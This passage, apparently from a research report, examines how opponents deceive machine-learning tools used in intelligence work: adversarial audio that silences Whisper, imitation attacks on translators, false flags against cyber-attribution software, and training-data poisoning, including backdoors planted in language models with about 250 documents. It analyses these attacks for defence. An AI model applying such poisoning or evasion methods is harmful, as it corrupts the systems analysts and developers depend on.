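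Invented text was more common when a larger share of the recording contained no voice. Intercepted calls have plenty of pauses, time on hold and background noise. Koenecke and colleagues found the invented text by transcribing each recording twice, because it usually changed from one run to the next. This method misses any invented text that comes out the same both times.

Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 recordings that had made it invent text still did. Koenecke and colleagues found no invented text from five rival companies' services and concluded that the problem was OpenAI's. But they tested those services only on the 187 recordings that had caused Whisper to fail, which is weak evidence about what would make the others invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) contradicts their conclusion, reporting that four other transcribers, among them Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR,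 produced text for 25 to 35 percent of recordings that contained only noise.

How often Whisper writes text for recordings without speech depends heavily on the sounds in them. Whisper large-v3 did so for 40 percent of such recordings in a 2025 experiment by Barański and colleagues, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87 percent on another collection. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran reduced that rate to 27 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

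### Audio altered to fool the transcriber

RAND's study of patches on a Jeep in the desert also covered intercepted speech. RAND assumed that the deceiver couldn't stop the defender from collecting a call and that the intended recipient still had to understand it. The team tested a speaker-identification program on Mandarin recordings of 100 people and compared a computed attack with three crude ones.

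| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by just 10 percent significantly impaired speaker identification, though people couldn't hear the difference. The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, which Carlini and Wagner designed in 2018 to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. When RAND used the attack to alter a recording of "we plan on retreating", it sounded the same to people, but the software transcribed it as "continue forward".

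That attack requires full knowledge of the transcriber, and it doesn't work reliably through the air. When RAND sent altered and unaltered recordings over a small radio, both arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe, so the attack failed but the defender got no usable transcript either. A human listener might have coped with the same static.

The crude changes are easier to detect and counter. In RAND's analysis, recordings with static, low volume or a reduced sampling rate each formed a separate cluster, while the computed attack was hard to tell from normal speech. A defender can also train on recordings with many sampling rates, or reduce every recording to the lowest rate before analysis.

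Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a sound that makes Whisper write nothing. Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece until it predicts a marker that means "end of text". Raina and colleagues looked for a short sound a, to play before any speech x, that maximises

P(first output = end marker | a followed by x)

multiplied over many training recordings. They adjusted the sound with the model's gradient and limited its loudness. The result lasts 0.64 seconds and probably sounds like static. It silenced each of eight versions of Whisper on more than 97 percent of new recordings, and on more than 90 percent of recordings from other collections.

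This attack has considerable limits. Raina and colleagues had full access to each version of Whisper and computed a separate sound for each. They expect that a sound is unlikely to work on a model it wasn't trained for. They added the sounds to audio files and didn't send them over a telephone line. The attack failed mostly on longer passages, and Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second pieces, so a caller would probably have to repeat the sound throughout a conversation. A defender can also catch silenced calls by comparing the length of the transcript with the amount of speech in the recording.

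### Attacking translation through a copy

A deceiver who can't see inside a translation system can build an imitation of it. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the translations they got back. They estimated that the data for an English–German copy could cost as little as $10. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. A copy of Google's Nepali–English system scored 22.0 against the original's 22.1, so the method also works for a language with little training data.

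They then used the copies' gradients to find small changes to English sentences that would turn a chosen German word into its opposite. The changes worked on the copies for 77 to 88 percent of sentences, and 12 to 23 percent of those successes also worked on the real service. Overall, the attack succeeded on about one sentence in five for Google and one in ten for Bing. In one case, changing a single number in a plea about dangerous heat led Google to produce a translation with a mild temperature of 22 °C. They also found a phrase that, in 76 of 100 tests, made Bing leave out both the phrase and whatever followed it.

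Attacks developed on the copy fooled Google about twice as often as attacks developed on an ordinary translation model. To make copying harder, Wallace and colleagues had a translation system select, from 100 alternative translations, one that would mislead a model learning from it. In a simulation with a different attack, the strongest setting of this defense lowered the success rate from 38 to 27 percent. The defense also made the translations slightly worse and required much more computing.

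All these attacks used written text, and the services have changed since 2020. If the input were speech, the speech recognizer would first have to transcribe the strange phrase correctly, which is unlikely for a string of unrelated word fragments. Written messages are a better target, especially if the analyst reads only the English translation, because anyone who knew the original language would notice the phrase at once.

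### Chains and single models

A single model can turn audio into translated text or a list of names without first producing a transcript. In *CV-18 NER* (2026), a single model for finding names in Arabic speech had an error rate of 37.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the best chain. A chain needs the right spelling to recognise a name, whereas a single model can use the sound. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that chains wrongly marked words as names 1.5 times as often as single models did. In noisy Korean recordings, Jung and Choi's audio model answered questions better than a chain built on a similar language model.

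None of these experiments measured translation of intercepted calls. A single model that translates speech directly needs training recordings paired with translations. MATERIAL's training packs contained transcribed calls and translated news but no translated calls, so they suit a chain of separate speech recognition and translation models. A single model also produces no transcript for a linguist to check.

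Whisper can translate speech directly into English, so Raina and colleagues tested whether sounds computed to silence its transcription also silenced its translation. The sounds silenced translation in at least 94 percent of cases with the smallest model and in 11 to 51 percent, depending on the language, with the largest one tested. A deceiver could instead compute a sound for translation.

### Keeping the alternatives and the recording

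Each stage in a chain can pass its uncertainty on to the next. *Finding consensus in speech recognition* introduced the confusion network, which lists the candidate words at each point in a sentence with their probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues used these lists in MATERIAL. They multiplied the probability that the caller said a word by the probability that it translates to the English search term, and took the highest result in the sentence. In the invented Pashto call, "Rahim" has a probability of 0.40. If it translates to "Rahim" in English with a probability of 0.95, the sentence scores 0.38 in a search for that name. A chain that kept only "Karim" would find nothing.

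They combined sentences by calculating the chance that at least one is relevant. Three sentences that each score 0.38 give

1 − (1 − 0.38)³ ≈ 0.76

This assumes that the errors are independent. A caller who pronounces "Rahim" unclearly will probably do so all three times, so the true figure is lower.

Alternative transcripts help only if one of them contains the right word. Bao had Whisper produce up to five versions of each question and searched with all of them, but this recovered at most 2.5 percent of the lost accuracy because the versions repeated the same wrong name. Replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the archive recovered up to 11 percent. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that giving a language model alternative transcripts improved its answers by about 4 percent when the transcript had errors, but made them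 worse when more than about 70 percent of the words were wrong. A computed attack may defeat the use of alternatives entirely, since the attack works by giving the wrong output a high probability.

Comparing transcripts from two speech recognition models can reveal errors, provided that the models don't share the same faults. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's own transcripts, so agreement between these models is weak evidence that a transcript is correct.

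Sung and colleagues propose a ledger that lists each fact in a summary and whether the conversation supports it. In their experiments, they checked the facts against human translations. An agency would normally have only the machine's transcript, which would wrongly confirm that Karim is going to Sarobi. Someone would have to listen to the recording to catch the error.

*Cross-language Information Retrieval* (2021) notes that skimming audio can take longer than skimming text. But if the software stores the time at which each name occurs, a linguist can check six names in a minute by playing ten seconds of audio for each. This works only for names that appear in a report, and a silenced call produces no report, so nobody has a reason to play it unless the agency also checks calls at random. If 1 percent of calls are silenced, a random sample of 200 has an 87 percent chance of including at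 least one. If the deceiver silences only five calls in 100,000, the chance is 1 percent.

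## Planting false clues for automated attribution of cyberattacks

Security companies and intelligence agencies call the search for the culprit behind a cyberattack "attribution", and a mistake can put the blame on another country. Much of this work starts with software that compares the intruder's files, servers and methods with those from earlier attacks. An intruder who knows what the software compares can plant a false flag, meaning evidence that points to someone else.

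Analysts name each set of attacks that seems to come from the same people. Most believe that the group called Lazarus is North Korean and that Sofacy, also known as APT28, belongs to Russian intelligence. Attribution software only finds which group a new file resembles, but a match links the file to everything analysts already believe about that group.

### What the software compares

Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016) describe most of these clues in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, drawing on their work at the security company Kaspersky. The table lists the clues roughly from easiest to hardest to forge.

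| Clue | What the software reads | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation time | A date and time stored in the program file | A change to one number |
| Text and language settings | Words in the code, folder names, the author's system language | A few foreign words or a different setting |
| Compiler record | A list of the tools that built the program | A copy of the record from another group's file |
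| Reused code | Functions that also occur in older malware | A sample of that malware and time to imitate it |
| Working hours | Times at which the intruders are active | Staff who keep another country's hours for months |
| Infrastructure | Servers, addresses and registration details | Servers that already have links to the other group |
| Methods and targets | How the intruders move through a network, and whom they attack | An operation planned around another group's habits and interests |

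*Indicator Removal*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists several cases of forged compilation times. InvisiMole's developers set the malware's compilation time to zero, which removes the clue without implicating anyone. Attackers' working hours are harder to fake when analysts estimate them from the victim's own logs. But analysts also estimate them from the compilation times of many malware samples, and a forger can shift all of those times by eight hours with a short script.

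Intruders can easily hide their location by working through other people's machines, but using infrastructure to impersonate another group is harder. According to Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, reused servers are often the most telling sign that a known group has returned. To fake that sign, a forger would have to take over a server that the group had used.

### False flags before 2018

The group Cloud Atlas, which researchers exposed in 2014, left conflicting clues about its origin. Its BlackBerry malware contained Arabic text and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen", and its Android version contained Hindi characters. Most of its connections seemed to come from South Korea, but the addresses belonged largely to home routers the group had hacked. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade report that the group probably also recognised researchers' computers and sent them unrelated malware of a Chinese type.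 They concede that some of the foreign text could have come with borrowed code.

Other intruders tried to blame a specific group. A driver in the espionage malware Duqu 2.0 contained "ugly.gorilla", the nickname of a Chinese officer whom the United States had charged with hacking. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade thought this could fool only an investigator who typed strings from the file into a search engine. Software that looks up strings in a list of known nicknames works similarly, so it could be fooled too.

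In 2015, an intruder called TigerMilk attacked Peruvian institutions with malware signed with a stolen certificate. The makers of Stuxnet, a famous piece of sabotage software, had used the same certificate, and the serial number matched exactly. TigerMilk's programs were clumsy by comparison and made computers unstable. The certificate had expired in 2010 and no longer helped the malware to run, so its only plausible purpose was to mislead.

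The Turla group, which most analysts consider Russian, used a better method in November 2012. When a European victim's security team began to investigate, Turla installed Quarian, a rare piece of Chinese malware that contacted servers in Beijing, and then removed its own tools. This misled the team, which spent many hours following the Chinese trail. Because the malware was genuine, software that labelled it "Quarian" would have been right, and no check of the file could have revealed a forgery.

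Kaspersky's analysts withheld some of the evidence for these cases, for legal and commercial reasons, so outsiders can't check all of them.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware shut down display screens, Wi-Fi and the Games' website, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. At one ski resort it also disabled the gates and lifts. Researchers named the program Olympic Destroyer. It stole passwords, used them to copy itself to other computers, and ran a "wiper" for an hour to destroy files on shared drives.

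Security companies soon found that the malware resembled the work of several groups. Software from the Israeli company Intezer matched 18.5 percent of the malware's code to a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. But Cisco Talos, the research team of the network company Cisco, pointed out that APT3's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in malware from APT10, another Chinese group.

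Other clues pointed to Lazarus. The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, and Lazarus had used the name evtchk.bat in a theft from a bank in Bangladesh. The malware also overwrote only the beginning of large files, as a Lazarus wiper did. Both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them.

Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* describes how much code-matching results depend on the threshold for a match. With a low enough threshold, the same code could support a coherent case for blaming North Korea, China or Russia.

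The strongest clue was the Rich header, a compiler record that Microsoft's tools write near the start of most Windows programs. Each entry gives a tool, its version and the number of components it produced, so together the entries can serve as a fingerprint of the computer and project that a program came from. A genuine header is useful evidence. *Lazarus Group* (2018) used the header to argue that Lazarus consists of several teams with different development environments.

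Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that the company's similarity software found a 100 percent match between the wiper's record and known Lazarus files, and no overlap with any other file the company had collected. The software evidently compared the record with other records but not with the program that contained it.

A rare fingerprint is strong evidence against coincidence, but not against copying. A match multiplies the odds that Lazarus wrote the wiper by

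P(match | Lazarus) / P(match | someone else)

As an invented example, suppose the odds that Lazarus was responsible were 1 to 20 before the match, and that Lazarus always leaves this record. If other programs contain it by accident one time in a million, the odds become 50,000 to 1 in favour of Lazarus. But if one in a hundred other attackers would copy it deliberately, the odds are only 5 to 1, however rarely it occurs by accident. A perfect match therefore deserves much less trust once forgers know about the clue.

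### How Kaspersky exposed the forgery

Kaspersky's analysts doubted the match because other evidence didn't fit Lazarus. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the program, whereas Olympic Destroyer contained the password "123". North Korea also had no obvious motive, since Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the ceremony. These inconsistencies didn't disprove the match, but they gave the analysts reason to look again. According to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*, the Kaspersky researcher Igor Soumenkov then noticed a problem with the header.

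The record listed Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and it began with the kind of instructions that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Kaspersky reconstructed the wiper's code, built it with the 2010 tools, and compared the two records.

| Entry | Record in the wiper | Record after rebuilding |
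|---|---|---|
| Components in C | 11, Visual Studio 6 | 58, Visual Studio 2010 |
| Components in C++ | 3, Visual Studio 6 | 14, Visual Studio 2010 |
| Components in assembly language | 5, version 6 tools | 8, version 10 tools |
| Imported functions | 77 | 99 |

The record matched the Lazarus program exactly, so someone must have copied it from there. Kaspersky also found a second version of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. This version had a genuine compiler record and skipped the one-hour delay before shutting computers down. Its compilation time was 10:42, about an hour and three quarters after the attack on the hotels began. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had built it in a hurry and forgotten to add the forged record. Compilation times are easy to fake, but the upload shows that the file existed by 13:46.

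Software could make the same check by testing whether each program's record fits its code. A forger could respond by building the malware with the old tools and matching the number of components. That is more work than copying a few dozen bytes, and the old tools may not support everything the malware has to do.

Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't identify the attackers. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had rented servers and hidden their connections through services that Sofacy had also used, but added that someone might be trying to frame Sofacy. It also considered whether Lazarus had forged the evidence against itself, presumably to clear its name once someone exposed the forgery, but found this unlikely.

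### Recognising programmers by their style

Some attribution software learns from programs labelled by author instead of looking for exact matches. It scores each known author for a given program and picks the one with the highest score. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, tested how well such software withstands deliberate changes in coding style.

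The researchers trained and tested two classifiers on 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight problems in a Google competition. One classifier used both vocabulary and grammatical structure, such as how a programmer nests commands. The other, a neural network, used only vocabulary. The test was to identify who had written solutions to a problem that wasn't in the training data.

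The attack rewrites a program without changing what it does. It may turn one kind of loop into another, rename variables, or replace a C++ printing command with the older C equivalent. A search program tries sequences of these changes, measures how each sequence affects the classifier's scores, and explores the promising ones further. It needs the scores but not access to the classifier's internals.

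| Test | Vocabulary and structure | Vocabulary only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 90% | 88% |
| Success at hiding the author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Success at imitating a chosen author, with two samples of that author's code | 77% | 81% |
| Success at imitation without samples | 71% | 69% |

Attribution accuracy fell to 1 percent under attack. Hiding the author usually required changing fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines, and imitating another programmer usually changed no more than ten. The imitation tests covered 20 programmers, each imitating all the others.

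Intelligence agencies won't let an intruder query their classifier, so the test that Quiring and colleagues ran without seeing the real classifier's scores matters more. They trained a surrogate model on different files by the same programmers and used it to develop the imitations. These succeeded 52 percent of the time against the classifier that used both vocabulary and structure.

Fifteen students and professionals then tried to tell rewritten files from originals. They were right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the professionals did no better than the students. They judged only whether a file looked altered, so the result doesn't show whether an expert would have attributed the code to the right person.

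Real malware is harder to attribute than the competition files, even when no one tries to mislead investigators. They usually have only the compiled program, which doesn't preserve the source code's layout or most of its variable names. Teams write malware over years and mix in borrowed code, whereas each competition file had a single author, who was always among the 204 candidates. The experiment is good evidence that style is easy to forge in source code, but weaker evidence about forging it in a compiled program.

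### Language models as attribution analysts

Language models now extract names, dates and methods from threat reports and suggest who was behind an attack. *CyLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o identified the right group in 40 percent of cases, compared with 80 and 84 percent for two much smaller models trained for the task. Newer general models may do better. However, a model that scores well on ordinary attacks can still be fooled by a false flag. For example, a model that had learned perfectly which compiler record belongs to which group would have blamed Lazarus for Olympic Destroyer, because the attackers had forged that record.

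*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on tests of three models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 350 reports on 86 groups. The models had to extract details such as the group's name, the start of the campaign and the vulnerabilities exploited. Reports about false flags are particularly difficult for this kind of software. The Cisco Talos article discusses Lazarus, APT3 and APT10 at length to explain why the evidence against each is inadequate, so a program that records the groups a report mentions could attribute the attack to any of them.

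*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tests whether a model can tell if a sign, such as text imitating another group's tools, is intentionally misleading. In another task, the model has to pick the group whose past methods match the observed ones. The two tasks conflict when an intruder has imitated another group's methods, because the best match is then the wrong answer. In a third task, the model writes a short explanation of the evidence, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of word overlap also used for translations. An explanation that names the wrong group could share nearly all its words with the correct one and still score well.

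### Imitating another group or preventing an answer

*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) distinguishes mimicry, which makes the evidence point strongly to another group, from obfuscation, which prevents any explanation from standing out. TigerMilk's certificate was mimicry, and Cloud Atlas's mixture of languages was obfuscation. Olympic Destroyer combined the two, with a precise forgery that pointed to North Korea and weaker clues that pointed to China.

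Pareschi proposes that software should name a culprit only if the best explanation scores above a threshold and clearly beats every explanation that contradicts it. In a worked example, the threshold is 0.75 and the required lead 0.10. Three explanations of an intrusion score as follows:

- ordinary but skilled criminals: 0.832
- a state collecting intelligence: 0.812
- a state imitating criminals: 0.799

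All three explanations pass the threshold, but the highest score is only 0.02 above the next, so the software does not attribute the attack to anyone. Instead, it outputs a request for evidence that would distinguish the explanations, such as whether the intruders ever tried to make money from their access.

Pareschi's analysis is theoretical, with a calculated example, and was not tested on real attacks. He acknowledges that the scenario and many of the inputs are illustrative. He also writes that attributing the attack to the criminals would be wrong, although the scenario doesn't establish who was responsible.

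The rule works best when the evidence is finely balanced. A successful forgery tips the evidence towards one group, and a 100 percent match for that group with no match for any other would satisfy almost any required lead. Pareschi accepts that no method can fully neutralise an opponent who understands it. The rule also helps obfuscators, who want the software to name nobody. The harm depends on the defender. A company can remove an intruder and change its passwords without knowing the culprit's nationality, but a government can't impose sanctions on an unknown country.

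### How a label returns as confirmation

Security companies exchange file fingerprints, server addresses and labels through threat feeds, which subscribers' software can import automatically. If one company shares a wrong label and others import it, the first company can mistake their matching labels for independent confirmation.

Suppose company A's software labels a file "Lazarus" because of its compiler record and sends the label to a shared feed. Companies B and C import the label and display it in their own products. The next day, A's software finds that B and C agree and raises its confidence from "possible" to "likely". An analyst at an intelligence agency now sees the same answer from three companies, although only A's software has examined the file. Sensors can also fail to be independent sources, but attribution software can copy a claim within minutes, without anyone deciding to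 repeat it.

The wrong label can also cause later misattributions. If A adds the file to its library of Lazarus malware, the library will contain the real attacker's code under the wrong name. When that attacker reuses the code, even without planting a false clue, the new file will match "Lazarus" too. Attackers can also plant such files to corrupt malware classifiers.

Olympic Destroyer shows only parts of this process. The worm added the passwords it stole to each new copy of itself. Researchers ran it on isolated test computers and uploaded the resulting copies to VirusTotal, a shared malware collection, so some samples there contained passwords from those computers. Software that counted every computer whose passwords appeared in a sample as a victim would have wrongly included the test computers. Microsoft also announced that it had detected a particular exploit in the malware, then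 withdrew the claim a couple of days later. A subscriber that had imported the announcement but not the withdrawal would have kept the error.

A feed can limit the damage by including each label's origin and basis, such as "automatic match of compiler record" or "analyst examined the code". Company A could then ignore any confirmation that originated with its own software. Corrections would also have to reach everyone who received the original label.

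### Evidence from outside the malware

A forged file can't alter what an agency has learned from intercepted messages, informants or access to the attackers' own computers. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think signals intelligence agencies are far better placed than private companies to attribute attacks, because the agencies may be able to go back through recorded traffic after discovering an attack. But the traffic may lead to a computer that the real intruder had taken over, and even catching an operator doesn't reveal who gave the order.

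The Olympic case supports their view. Within weeks of the attack, the Washington Post cited two unnamed American officials who blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Kaspersky correctly objected that nobody could verify such reports, but governments later made the same accusation openly. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (October 2020) stated that the GRU had tried to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's cybersecurity agency judged it at least 95 percent likely that a particular GRU unit was responsible.

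On the same day, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) accused two officers of that unit, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court has tested these accusations. Researchers call the unit Sandworm, so Kaspersky's suspicion of Sofacy had pointed to the right country but the wrong group.

Cisco Talos noted that agencies with such evidence are often the least willing to publish it, because doing so could reveal how they obtained it. A false flag can therefore succeed without fooling them. The Cipher Brief argues that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in attribution, and thereby the political will to respond. An accused government can quote the companies that blamed someone else. In this case it could do so for 32 months before Britain and the United States publicly named the GRU.

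## Corrupting models through the data they are trained on

Software that recognises tanks, radars or voices learns from labelled examples. A deceiver who influences those examples can cause errors months or years later, sometimes without having to disguise anything when the software is used. Malware classifiers are vulnerable in the same way. If a malware library lists one group's code under another group's name, every classifier trained on it learns the mistake.

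### Examples supplied by the opponent

An opponent controls part of the data used to train an intelligence agency's models, even without breaking into any computer. An agency building a detector for another country's missile launcher has to use pictures of launchers that the other country parked, painted and covered as it liked, whereas a company building a stop-sign detector can photograph as many stop signs as it wants. The other country also controls what its radars and radios transmit when the agency records them. Rare equipment makes the problem worse, because a single parade may provide most of the pictures an agency has of a new launcher.

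Strom's *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), a thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, describes a French proposal to train software on open-source images of military vehicles. The army that owns the vehicles could corrupt the software by posting altered photographs online, with correct labels, for the developers to collect.

### False labels and misleading true ones

The simplest way to poison training data is to include mislabelled examples. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a traffic-sign model trained on a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign".

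An agency's own analysts or contractors usually label its training data, so a deceiver needs an accomplice among them or an object that fools them. If an analyst labels a plywood aircraft "fighter", the model learns to associate the overhead appearance of plywood with fighters and will probably flag the next plywood aircraft more readily. A detector retrained on its own detections can repeat such errors without an analyst's involvement.

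Correctly labelled data can also mislead a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes models that learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An army could exploit this by parking a certain type of crane truck beside its launchers whenever a satellite passes. Every picture labelled "launcher" would contain a launcher, so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes, but the model might learn to look for the crane. In wartime the army would move its launchers without the cranes, and the model could miss them while raising false alarms at building sites.

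Researchers have also made changes too small for people to see in correctly labelled pictures, so that a model trained on them misclassifies a chosen image. A satellite camera probably couldn't record such small changes, so this method is better suited to photographs that the deceiver publishes than to scenes that the deceiver stages.

### A routine staged for years

Some software looks for unusual activity instead of particular objects. Suppose a program counts the trucks at a depot each week and raises an alert when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average. If the depot averages 40 trucks, with a standard deviation of 5, the program raises an alert when it counts more than 55.

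The deceiver now brings in 60 more trucks for one week in every four and keeps this up for years. The average rises to 55, and the standard deviation becomes

√(5² + 0.25 × 0.75 × 60²) ≈ 26

The threshold is now about 134, so an invasion force of 120 trucks raises no alert. Every count in the training data was accurate.

A better program would recognise two kinds of week, one with about 40 trucks and one with about 100, and would still flag 120 as unusual. The deceiver would then have to stage exercises with 120 trucks, which would use fuel and crews' time, and the first few would cause alarm. People get used to routines as well, but an analyst may ask why this month's exercise includes a field hospital, which a program that counts only trucks would miss.

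### Signals kept for wartime

Armed forces also keep some radar and radio settings, called wartime reserve modes, unused in peacetime. A model trained on peacetime signals therefore has no examples of the signals that will matter most in a war. This isn't poisoning, because nothing false enters the training data.

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

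where s_i is the score for type i and the sum runs over all the types it knows. Suppose an air-defence radar switches to a reserve mode, and the classifier's scores are 2.0 for a weather radar, 0.5 for an air-traffic radar and −1.0 for the air-defence radar's peacetime mode. The formula gives the weather radar 79 percent. That figure only compares the known types with one another, so it can be high even when the signal resembles none of them.

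The defender can add a rule that rejects unfamiliar signals and sends them to an analyst. The side with the reserve mode can't let its crews practise openly with it, and once the mode has been used, the defender can record the signal and retrain the classifier.

### How a bull's-eye turned a person into a teddy bear

To plant a backdoor, an attacker chooses a trigger and the error it should cause, then adds training examples that pair the two. The rest of the training data stays correct. Training fits the model to all the examples, and only the trigger distinguishes the false ones, so the model learns to give the false answer when the trigger is present.

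In *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain*, Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with a physical object at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). They planted a backdoor in a common object detector during its training, with a bull's-eye pattern as the trigger. When a person appeared with the pattern, the detector reported a teddy bear. It still correctly identified people without the pattern, and the pattern had no effect on other objects. According to APL, one researcher planted the backdoor in a matter of hours.

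Drenkow and colleagues show that a physical trigger can work, but they give no success rate or maximum distance. The camera still has to resolve the pattern, as it does with an adversarial patch. However, a trigger can be much simpler than a patch, perhaps just a few broad stripes on a roof, because the attacker trains the model to respond to it and doesn't have to find an existing weakness.

An inconspicuous trigger may be less reliable. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which a single image classifier contained 16 backdoors. Small inserted pictures, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, caused the planted error 92 to 98 percent of the time, compared with only 18 to 43 percent for ordinary objects, such as a fork or a potted plant.

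Other backdoors could hide objects or act as decoys more directly. *BadDet+* (2026) reviews attacks on object detectors, including ones that make them miss real objects or detect objects that aren't there.

### Buying part of a data set for $60

Large public image datasets often contain only captions and web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone can buy such a domain and serve different pictures from the old addresses. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures.

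The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose pictures already have useful ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of the data set. They replaced 1,000 pictures, trained a model on the altered copy, and got it to give one chosen image the wrong label 60 percent of the time. A deceiver would usually want a much broader error, because getting one photograph of a launcher misclassified doesn't hide the launcher in other photographs.

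They also bought a few domains from each data set and monitored the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but found no evidence that anyone had ever carried out such an attack.

Publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each picture lets developers reject any that have changed. Six of the ten data sets in the study adopted such checks. A hash doesn't help if the original picture was misleading, for example if an army published doctored photographs of its own vehicles.

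Text collections have a similar weakness. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could estimate when the snapshot would reach a particular article and edit the article just before then. The snapshot would keep the false text even after editors corrected the live page.

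### What 250 documents did

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large language model as in a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

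The planted behaviour was very simple: the models wrote normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produced gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. In further experiments, Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German, or to comply with harmful requests, when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor, but the experiments didn't establish that 250 would be enough for these behaviours.

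None of this shows that 250 documents could make a model give false answers about an order of battle, the list of an army's units with their strengths and locations. A meaningless trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other document contradicts what the model learns about it. But every true report that a brigade is in the north would contradict a false report that it is in the south. The false report would also have to affect answers to many differently worded questions, whereas the model only had to produce gibberish after one exact phrase.

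Developers also train a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that. In their experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor that made a model switch to German.

Reese and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to planting a belief. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training text manipulated a model's beliefs in a way that survived later training, while 0.001 percent was enough for an attack that only made the model useless. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.1 percent would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. The number needed may be far lower, since their results suggest that percentages are the wrong measure. The experiment also didn't establish the minimum for planting a false belief, which could be lower than 0.1 percent.

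A deceiver who only wants to mislead an analyst about one brigade can plant a false document in the archive, which is easier than corrupting a model's training data. The experiments with research agents showed that one such document is often enough if the software retrieves it for the right question.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding good training data strengthened the effect of bad data. They trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training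 data, that figure rose to 60.5 percent.

In the original data, every digit from 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to associate the label with the digit's shape, the patch, or both. With the clean digits included, shape no longer predicted the label, so the network relied more on the patch, even on digits that nobody had poisoned. Adding 9,000 more examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the error to 6.2 percent, so the type of clean data mattered more than the amount.

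Clarke and colleagues summarise the effect with a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

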